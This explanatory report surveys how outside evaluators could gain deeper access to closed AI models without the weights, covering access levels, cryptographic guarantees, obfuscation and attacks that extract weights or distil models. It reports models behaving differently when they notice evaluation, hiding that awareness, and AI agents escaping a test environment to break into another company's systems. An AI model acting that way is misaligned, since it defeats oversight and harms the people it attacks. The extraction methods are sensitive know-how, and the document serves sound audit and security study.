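# Sharing access to an AI model without sharing its weights: obfuscation and provable guarantees

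## Why outsiders want deeper access and developers keep the weights

An AI model consists of its weights, a large collection of numbers set by training, and its architecture, a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with an input. Companies that run closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the models' answers and keep the weights to themselves. Outside researchers who want to check these models for dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour often see little more than the answers. "Structured access" usually refers to arrangements that let outsiders study the inside of a model, or run chosen analyses on it, without holding a copy. Some of these arrangements rely on contracts and supervised rooms. Others rely on mathematics or special hardware, and their designers' claims about what the outsider cannot learn vary widely in strength.

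### Weights, layers and three parties

Most of the arithmetic in a modern model is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a row of numbers X, multiplies it by a grid of weights W and passes on the result, Y = XW. Suppose X = (1, 2) and the two rows of W are (3, 0) and (1, −1). Then

Y = (1·3 + 2·1, 1·0 + 2·(−1)) = (5, −2).

The four numbers in W stay the same for every input, but the 5 and the −2 change with the input. They are activations, the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an output. Between layers the model applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which turns (5, −2) into (5, 0). Without such steps, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. In a language model, the last layer gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits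 into probabilities. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, estimated that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

Sharing access to a model involves three parties. The developer trained the model and owns the weights. The evaluator is an outside auditor or researcher who examines the model. The host operates the computers that run the model, and may be the developer, a cloud company or, in some proposals, the evaluator. The developer wants to hide the weights from the evaluator and from any host it does not control. The evaluator wants to hide its tests from the developer, who could otherwise patch the model's answers on exactly those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

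### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what an evaluator might get at each level and what the developer risks by granting it.

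| Level | What the evaluator can see or do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model before release; possibly also read its written-out reasoning, sample earlier training checkpoints, use a version without harmlessness training, switch safety filters off | Little leakage of the model itself |
| Grey-box | See logits or log-probabilities, some activations and the safety filters' verdicts; change how the model picks tokens; fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data | Architectural details, such as the width of the layers |
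| White-box | See and change all activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune with a custom training objective; test the safety filters directly | Recovery of internal parameters, possibly the weights |

In the table, fine-tuning means further training on a small set of new examples. A gradient lists, for each weight or input value, how much a chosen score would change if that value changed slightly.

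Researchers draw the borders between the table's levels in different places. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning with the white-box techniques, so describing an audit only as "grey-box" doesn't establish whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also define a fourth kind, de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to make that copy. If that is right, a scheme that provided de facto white-box access securely would let the evaluator run every analysis that full white-box access allows.

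Evaluators need documentation and time as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine these, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All three levels assume at least 20 business days, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the middle level, AL2, today. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

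### The case against testing outputs alone

The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues was the first to argue in full that testers need more than a model's outputs. It starts from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs matter, and the guesses tend to miss backdoors (bad behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training). A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot show that there are none.

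With gradients, an evaluator can search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing, because gradients point towards the change in the input that would do most to cause a failure. Casper and colleagues observe that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by such a search on an openly available model and happened to transfer. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful knowledge that developers have trained a model to withhold. A small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training, so an evaluator who can fine-tune gets a better idea of what the model would do if its weights leaked.

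Their example of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, concerns flattery. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model shifts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With only the model's outputs, the auditor can collect conversations and look for a shift. With its internal activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model cannot pander in this way than any number of transcripts.

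Casper and colleagues argue largely by surveying existing research, and much of their evidence comes from image classifiers and open models. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that interpretability methods remain imperfect.

A newer argument, with better data behind it, is that models now often notice when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being under evaluation raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow these edits. Reading the reasoning is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.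 Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic and the o3 experiment was a joint project with OpenAI.

Outsiders can get very little access even after a security incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

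### Why developers refuse

Weights are the most expensive thing an AI company makes, but a thief can use them cheaply. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost, but still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be readable from their shape. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

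The thief also escapes supervision. A company can monitor what customers do through its interface and cut them off. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, pointed out that this monitoring stops mattering once someone runs the model independently. He added that whoever holds the weights can fine-tune away the built-in guardrails, and no one can recall the copy. By RAND's count, this had already happened to one leading model by 2024, and perhaps to a second.

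In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the episode among the risks of third-party access. Meta had placed few restrictions on the copies, so the leak is better evidence of the risks of loose distribution than of the risks evaluators pose as a group. Casper and colleagues suspect that a developer's own staff are a bigger danger to its know-how, because rival companies keep hiring them. But Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to competitors, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

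Keeping the weights private does not fully protect the developer. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to train its own models on OpenAI's answers, a practice known as distillation. Hurel and colleagues class that as model theft, although no weights were transferred. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, but the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore has to work out what someone could learn from each released number, which is harder than checking whether the weights themselves were released.

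Evaluators usually need the results of computations on the weights and rarely the weights themselves, which leaves some room for a bargain. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read them freely, so a developer can put them behind an interface that resists copying. But *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an impasse in which evaluators need internal computations and providers will not expose them for fear of losing trade secrets.

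### How much does deeper access help?

Until recently, the argument for deeper access rested mostly on the intuition that more access is better. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the effect of access. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor may see as input and outputs a verdict. Then they varied three resources together: how far into the model the probe could reach (access), how many queries it was trained on (data), and how many parameters it had (compute). They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds, on three audit tasks.

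| Audit task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap: how far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, logit, then three hidden layers from the output inward | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation: did the developer pass off the answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | As above | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
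| Lie detection: is the reply a lie? | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | Reply text, summary of token probabilities, then hidden layers from the output inward | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Deeper access hardly improved estimates of the fairness gap. It cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

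The results were different for manipulation, where the simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to another input, chosen so that the answer looked plausible but was wrong. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of how much data or compute they had. Access to the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. With access to all of these, probes averaged roughly 0.69, which is clearly better than guessing but still weak. Probes with more resources did better, though queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

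For detecting lies, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More data did not make up for the lack of hidden layers, since 3,000 transcripts without them gave 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. But results differed a lot between models. From the reply text alone, the probes reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept helping.

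These probes were trained only on lies a model tells because its instructions order it to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one setting, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and adding hidden layers made the scores slightly worse than using token probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra access let the probes overfit to the training lies. An auditor looking for spontaneous deception should probably be very skeptical of the 0.98.

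The study undermines the idea that one level of access is correct for every audit. A developer has decent grounds to refuse access to internals for a fairness audit, but much weaker grounds when the worry is that someone has doctored the answers. The study does not overturn the earlier case for white-box access, because it tested access only up to activations. Much of the argument in Casper and colleagues depends on gradients, fine-tuning and direct inspection of weights, which the study did not test. Two of its three tasks also used toy classifiers with five input features.

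The lie-detection probe achieved the gains above using each layer's values averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers, rather than raw activations. Some useful audits may therefore need far less than full access to the model's internals, though how much even a compressed signal reveals about the model is a separate question.

### Five ways to share the computation and keep the copy

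Researchers have proposed five kinds of technical schemes. In weight scrambling, the developer reorders, rescales or partly masks the weights so a copy looks unusable, and keeps secret the information needed to correct the computation. Noise schemes hide weights or activations by adding random numbers to them, then remove the effect later. Homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties, who get a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Enclaves are regions of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator, so the model can run on a computer whose owner cannot read the model.

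## What makes a security claim a guarantee

Some schemes for sharing a model are backed by mathematical proofs, and others by a chip maker's assurances or a record of failed attacks. Their designers tend to say that all of them protect the weights, but that claim is too vague to prove or refute. A complete security claim states who the adversary is, what it can see and do, what it may learn, and what assumptions the claim depends on. A provable guarantee states all of these and includes a proof that, if the assumptions hold, the adversary learns no more than the claim allows.

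### Adversaries

Cryptographers sort adversaries by behaviour. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from everything it receives. A malicious adversary may also depart from the protocol, for instance by sending made-up values instead of computing them. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, describes the semi-honest adversary as very weak. A party may be able to break a protocol that is secure against semi-honest adversaries merely by choosing its random numbers non-randomly. Such a protocol still prevents accidental leaks, which can be enough for parties that broadly trust each other.

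Most cryptographic work on language models assumes semi-honest parties, according to *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). This survey of methods for running transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on hidden data acknowledges that the methods resist malicious parties less well. It also says that if a party deviates, for example by refusing to send data, the computation stops but the data stay private. That seems right for a refusal, but it isn't true of every deviation, as Lindell's example of the random numbers shows.

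An adversary's location matters too. A remote adversary reaches the model only over a network, by sending queries or breaking into software. A physical adversary can reach the machine itself, and can also probe its memory chips or measure its power consumption. A cloud company that runs the agreed software but logs everything is a physical, semi-honest adversary. An evaluator who chooses queries to reconstruct the weights is a remote adversary and may not be breaking any rule, because many protocols let participants choose their inputs freely.

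For a detailed example, take the threat model in Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The paper studies schemes that run a model on a customer's device. An enclave does the light work and hands scrambled weights to the device's graphics chip for the heavy multiplications. The adversary is the device's owner, who is semi-honest and can

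- record everything that passes between the enclave and the graphics chip, including several differently scrambled versions of the same weights;
- identify the public model from which the developer started;
- query the protected model to collect a small set of labelled examples, typically under 1% of the original training data.

The adversary is the device's owner, who wins by building a surrogate model about as accurate as the original. Zhou and colleagues exclude side channels, meaning leaks through traces such as timing or power use, even though the adversary has the device. A scheme could therefore pass every test under this threat model and still fail against an owner with the equipment to measure those traces.

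### Rewriting "the weights are protected"

The same security claim means something very different for an evaluator on the network than for a cloud company that hosts the model in an enclave. The details below are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Evaluator | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | A remote, malicious party | A physical, semi-honest party |
| What can it see and do? | Send any 10,000 queries and read the answers and logits | Run the agreed software and watch encrypted memory, network traffic and timing |
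| What may it learn? | Those answers and logits, and whatever follows from them | The model's approximate size and how much people use it |
| What is assumed? | The developer's servers enforce the limit and have no exploitable flaw | The chip maker built the enclave correctly and kept its signing keys secret |

The claim about the evaluator could be true and the weights could still leak, if someone can calculate them from 10,000 sets of logits. The claim about the host does not cover a host that tampers with the hardware. To protect against tampering, a company would need a different claim, with "malicious" in the first row and a stronger assumption in the last.

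### The ideal-functionality definition

Of the four parts, what the adversary may learn is the hardest to define. A rule that the adversary must learn nothing about the weights is hard to make precise, because the adversary often knows something about them already, such as which public model the developer started from. Lindell makes the same point about encryption, noting that an eavesdropper may already know that a message is in English, whatever cipher is used.

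Cryptographers define security by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one, in which a trusted party collects everyone's inputs, does the computation and gives each participant only the result meant for it. The rule the trusted party follows is called the ideal functionality. The real protocol is secure if whatever the adversary sees could have been produced from its own input and permitted output alone.

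To prove this, a cryptographer writes a program called a simulator. The simulator gets the adversary's input and permitted output, but not the secret, and must fabricate every message the adversary would have received. If the adversary can't distinguish the fabricated messages from the real ones, then it learned nothing from the real ones beyond what it could have worked out from its input and permitted output.

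Suppose a developer splits a secret weight, 7, between two hosts, using arithmetic that wraps round at 10. It draws a random digit, say 5, for host A, and gives host B 7 − 5 = 2. Adding the two shares gives back 7. Host B sees only the 2, and whatever the weight, it was equally likely to see any digit from 0 to 9. A simulator for host B can therefore draw a random digit without knowing the weight, and anything host B can work out from its share, it could also work out from that random digit.

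In most protocols the fakes are not perfect, and the definition asks only that no efficient program can tell them from the real messages. For every such program D,

|Pr[D(real messages) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated messages) = 1]| ≤ μ(n).

Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and μ(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. To simulate an encrypted message, the simulator can encrypt a string of zeros. An adversary that noticed the difference could tell two encryptions apart, which a secure cipher rules out.

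Malicious adversaries complicate the proof because they can replace their inputs. The simulator must determine which input the adversary effectively used before it can produce messages that fit the output. The ideal functionality must also state which disruptions are allowed, such as whether a party may stop the protocol early. In *MPC Study Group*, online notes on Lindell's tutorial, jspenger contrasts the ideal-functionality definition with listing known attacks and proving that the protocol resists each of them. Under the ideal-functionality definition, the designer lists what the adversary is allowed to do, and the proof must rule out everything else.

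However, the definition doesn't limit what the permitted output itself reveals. Take the small grid of weights W from the previous section, with rows (3, 0) and (1, −1), and an ideal functionality that returns XW for any X the evaluator chooses. For X = (1, 0) the result is (3, 0), which is the first row of W, and for X = (0, 1) it is the second. The evaluator now has all the weights, but the protocol still meets the definition, since the trusted party would have returned the same numbers. The outputs of real models reveal the weights much less directly, but a proof that the protocol is secure doesn't show whether those outputs are safe to release.

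### Four grounds for believing a claim

The split between two hosts has an information-theoretic security proof, which holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power because a single share contains no information about the secret. In practice, the guarantee still requires that the two hosts never pool their shares and that the random digit is truly random and never reused.

Other proofs start from a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be hard, and one of the most important is learning with errors, or LWE. Someone chooses a secret row of numbers s and publishes a grid of random numbers A together with s·A + e, where e is a row of small random errors and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. With them, researchers assume that no efficient program can even tell s·A + e from a row of random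 numbers. A proof based on LWE shows how to convert any successful attack on the scheme into a way to solve LWE. Cryptographers have built homomorphic encryption this way.

Such a problem can turn out to be easier than people thought. In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, the regular grids of points whose geometry underlies LWE. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the results came from unreleased Claude models. They include a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE that use lattices with extra algebraic structure, added to make encryption more efficient. For a fixed number of structured components, the algorithm's running time grows like n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected the running time of any attack to grow much faster.

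The result has no practical use so far. CIRG, a group of cryptographers formed to review such discoveries, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need vastly more computation against current US encryption standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the standards. They also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the speed-up does not apply directly to how they scale. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, concludes more generally that weakening a hardness assumption need not break the systems built on it. CIRG nevertheless expects the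 attack to improve, and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Such improvements matter especially to a developer that sends out encrypted weights, because someone who stores them today can try again in ten years, though by then the model may be worth little.

A developer who uses an enclave trusts the manufacturer to have designed the chip without exploitable flaws and to protect the keys the chip uses to sign its attestations. Depending on the design, the developer may also have to trust the host not to physically attack the hardware. Outsiders can test some of these assumptions, but no theorem rules out a manufacturing defect or a stolen signing key.

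Finally, a designer's only evidence may be that nobody has broken the scheme yet. Zhou and colleagues report that designers of schemes for scrambling weights usually show that a few obvious ways of undoing the scrambling fail, and then declare the scheme secure. Their own attack extracted good surrogate models from several such published schemes. They then proposed a stronger scheme, but tested it only against that same attack, without adapting the attack to the new defence, and they state that they do not claim universal security for it.

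Confidence in LWE also comes from the last ground, failed attacks, since nobody has proved that LWE is hard. The difference is who has tried to break it and for how long. Researchers have studied LWE since 2005, many systems depend on it, and anyone who solved it would become famous. A new way of scrambling weights may have had one serious critic, or none apart from its designers.

A paper's theorems may prove something other than security. For example, designers of scrambled-weight schemes can prove that the enclave recovers exactly XW from the scrambled computation, but this proof of correctness would hold even if the scrambling hid nothing.

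### Why counting keys is not a proof

The number of possible keys, which designers sometimes cite to defend a scheme, matters only if an adversary has no better method than trying them all. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. Puzzle solvers still break it by hand, because the most common symbol in an encrypted English text probably stands for E and each correct guess makes the next one easier.

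Reordering the columns of a weight matrix has the same weakness on a larger scale. A layer with 4,096 columns has more than 10^13,000 possible column orders. But swapping the columns of W above gives the rows (0, 3) and (−1, 1), which contain the same numbers as before. An adversary who can recognise individual columns, for example because they resemble those of a public model, does not need to search through the orders. Designers of one family of faster secure-computation schemes similarly argued that shuffling protected activations because there were so many possible orders, and other researchers then broke those schemes.

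A proof of secrecy has to address what the adversary sees. In the example with two hosts, the random digit had only ten possible values, so an adversary could try them all instantly. Doing so would not reveal the weight, because every possible weight fits the 2 that host B received equally well. A scheme with 10^13,000 possible keys would hide the weight less well than these ten if it lacked that property.

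### Obfuscating weights and obfuscating programs

"Obfuscation" can mean two different things. Weight obfuscation, the scrambling described earlier, comes without a proof that the weights stay hidden. Cryptographic program obfuscation converts any program into another that behaves identically and provably hides how it works. The recipient runs the converted program on ordinary inputs and needs no secret to read the results.

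Software companies have long scrambled the logic of their programs to stop customers from copying or changing them. In his introduction to the subject, *Obfuscation*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares this practice to the Caesar cipher and notes that people regularly break such protections. Theorists wanted a method with a proof of security. Their ideal was a "virtual black box", where anything someone could efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also efficiently compute by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. In the previous section's terms, having the code would be no better than having black-box access.

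In 2001 a group of theorists proved that no method can do this for every program. The full version of their paper is Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. The main idea is to run a program on its own code. Imagine a program that contains two long random passwords, α and β, and has two functions:

- given α, it returns β, and given anything else, it returns 0;
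- given another program as input, it runs that program on α, and reveals a secret if the result is β.

Someone who can only send queries will never guess α, and so cannot write a program that turns α into β. But anyone who holds the code, even in obfuscated form, can feed it to the second function and get the secret, because the obfuscated code must still turn α into β. The full proof takes more work, partly because it deals with circuits, whose limited input size may be too small to hold the circuit's own description.

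Barak and colleagues extended the result to obfuscators with unlimited computing time and to obfuscated programs that are only approximately correct. If problems such as factoring are hard, the result also applies to very shallow circuits made of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, much as a simple artificial neuron does. But they call their counterexamples "somewhat contrived". The theorem rules out a universal method with the virtual black-box property, but leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular useful program, such as a language model.

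### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Researchers then turned to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal that Barak and colleagues had suggested. Under iO, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient adversary who sees the obfuscated version of one can tell which one was obfuscated.

The promise of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is weaker than it sounds. Swapping two internal units of a neural network and their connections leaves its outputs unchanged, so iO would hide which arrangement the developer had used. But it wouldn't necessarily hide anything that an adversary can work out from every program with the same behaviour. An obfuscator with unlimited time could satisfy the definition by always returning the shortest equivalent program, which might reveal a lot.

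For years every proposed construction of iO relied on new assumptions that its designers had introduced for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based entirely on problems with a long history of their own. It needs four assumptions, in a strong form that rules out even some attacks running far longer than the usual limit:

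- LWE;
- learning parity with noise, a relative of LWE in which errors are rare but can be large;
- the existence of very simple random-number generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits;
- a standard assumption about pairs of algebraic groups, which cryptographers already used for other kinds of encryption.

The construction showed that iO is possible if those problems are hard. Vitalik Buterin, however, puts the running time of such schemes somewhere above λ^10, where λ is a security parameter usually set at 100 or 120. At λ = 100, that is 10^20 before any constant factors. In a second article, *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) estimates that running one such scheme would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

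Faster versions rely partly on less-tested assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) speeds up one step by an estimated factor of at least 2^118, using a new assumption called all-product LWE. They explain why one known attack does not apply to it, but it has not had the years of scrutiny that LWE has. Another step now takes up most of the computation, and in their abstract, revised in June 2026, they still describe iO as "far from practical".

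Experiments have used only tiny circuits. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an Ethereum Foundation team that includes Suegami, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. Four bits allow only sixteen inputs, so a short table could list everything such a circuit does. The team's plan for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, put overall progress at 10% and set a third-quarter target of inputs of at least 64 bits, whereas a leading language model takes whole documents as input.

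Even a fast and perfect obfuscator would suit evaluators and developers badly. Evaluators could not get activations or gradients unless the developer built the relevant analysis into the program before obfuscating it. The developer would also be handing over a working copy of the model, which the recipient could duplicate and run without supervision. Vitalik Buterin identifies preventing copying as the major thing obfuscation cannot do.

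### White-box cryptography

In white-box cryptography, a company hides a secret key inside code that it gives to the adversary. Film and music services have used it for copy protection, where the customer's device has to decrypt a film without letting the customer extract the key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested a similar idea when they introduced public-key encryption in 1976. They thought one might obtain it by making an encryption program so confusing that nobody could work out how to reverse it. The public-key systems that people adopted rest on hard mathematical problems instead.

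In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues published a white-box version of AES, the standard encryption cipher. They merged the key into a large set of lookup tables and scrambled each table with secret random transformations that cancelled out between neighbouring tables. A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values, but in 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed that someone holding the tables could recover the key in about 2^30 steps, or roughly a billion, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The tables together still had to compute AES, whose structure is public, and this limited what the scrambling could hide.

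Other designers proposed repairs, and other attackers broke many of those. In a public contest in 2017, entrants submitted 94 white-box AES programs without having to reveal how they hid the key. Attackers broke every one, and the longest-lasting survived 28 days. These failures do not prove that white-box AES is impossible, but Barak and colleagues proved that for some otherwise secure encryption schemes, anyone can recover the key from any program that encrypts with it, so no method of hiding the key can work for every cipher.

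An adversary attacking scrambled weights is in much the same position. It has the scrambled weights and often knows the architecture, and the scrambled model must still produce correct outputs. Its task is easier in one respect, because a cipher key with a few wrong bits is useless, while a model with slightly wrong weights may work almost as well as the original, and the adversary can train the remaining errors away. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an accurate surrogate as a successful attack, even if its weights don't exactly match the original ones.

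## What outputs, activations and gradients reveal about the weights

A protocol can meet the ideal-functionality definition and still reveal the model, because the definition allows whatever can be inferred from the permitted output. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) makes this exception explicit. Its scheme splits a model between a trusted server and an untrusted device, and is defined as secure if the device gets no more information than it could by querying the full model. The paper notes that copying a model from its ordinary answers exploits the intended use of the service, so the danger exists however well the developer guards the machines. How much leaks depends on whether the evaluator receives text, scores, internal values or gradients.

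### Text: copying behaviour

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor who uses it without permission gets an imitation with its own weights, but doesn't learn the original model's weights.

Text is an inefficient way to extract a model's exact weights. Each token is chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so it carries at most 17 bits of information, and a 1,000-token answer carries at most about two kilobytes. If the weights fill one terabyte and nobody can guess or compress them, an exact copy would take nearly 500 million such answers, even if every bit revealed something new.

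Imitating a model's abilities takes much less than recovering its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an ordinary busy customer could easily match.

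In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused of distillation. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The accusations come from American competitors and the US government. The number of exchanges is a better measure of how much output was taken than of how much the copies gained from it.

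The most valuable text a model produces is often the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Companies hide much of this reasoning, partly because it makes good training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated conversations until the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. A proof that the protocol was secure would not have helped, because the operators got the reasoning through the permitted output.

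Developers can make such harvesting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, links the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can only count the harvesting it recognises, so the real reduction may be smaller.

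An evaluator's transcripts would make training data as good as that from 24,000 anonymous accounts, though an evaluator is easier to supervise. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when an evaluator can only query a model and high when it can read the model's internals. They recommend rules on how evaluators store and delete transcripts, and contracts that ban "distillation-style" data logging.

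### Logits: the last layer of the model

An outsider who can see a model's logits can calculate some of its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract precise weights from commercial language models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They recovered the last layer, which produces the logits.

The attack worked because the internal state that enters this layer is much narrower than the vocabulary. Imagine a model whose final state is just two numbers, a and b, and whose vocabulary has four tokens, with logits

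(a, b, a + b, a − b).

A state of (1, 0) gives the response (1, 0, 1, 1), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other response is a combination of these two. For example, the state (2, 3) gives (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first plus three times the second. Although each response has four numbers, all responses lie on a flat two-dimensional surface. Someone who collects enough of them can see that the model's width is two and can work out the last layer from the tilt of the surface.

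In a real model, the last layer is a matrix W with l rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and h columns, where h is the model's width. Meta's LLaMA models have l = 32,000 and h between 4,096 and 8,192. If the columns of H are the internal states for many prompts, the logits are Q = WH, so Q has at most h linearly independent columns.

The logits don't fix W completely, because for any invertible h × h matrix G,

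WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H).

An outsider therefore can't tell W from WG. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how to narrow this ambiguity. Language models usually normalise the final state, which puts all states on a sphere and all logits on a stretched sphere. Fitting that stretched sphere leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. But OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers add a bias to the score of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, a customer could recover the remaining logits. OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed the model widths it recovered.

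| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Correct, but withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Correct, but withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

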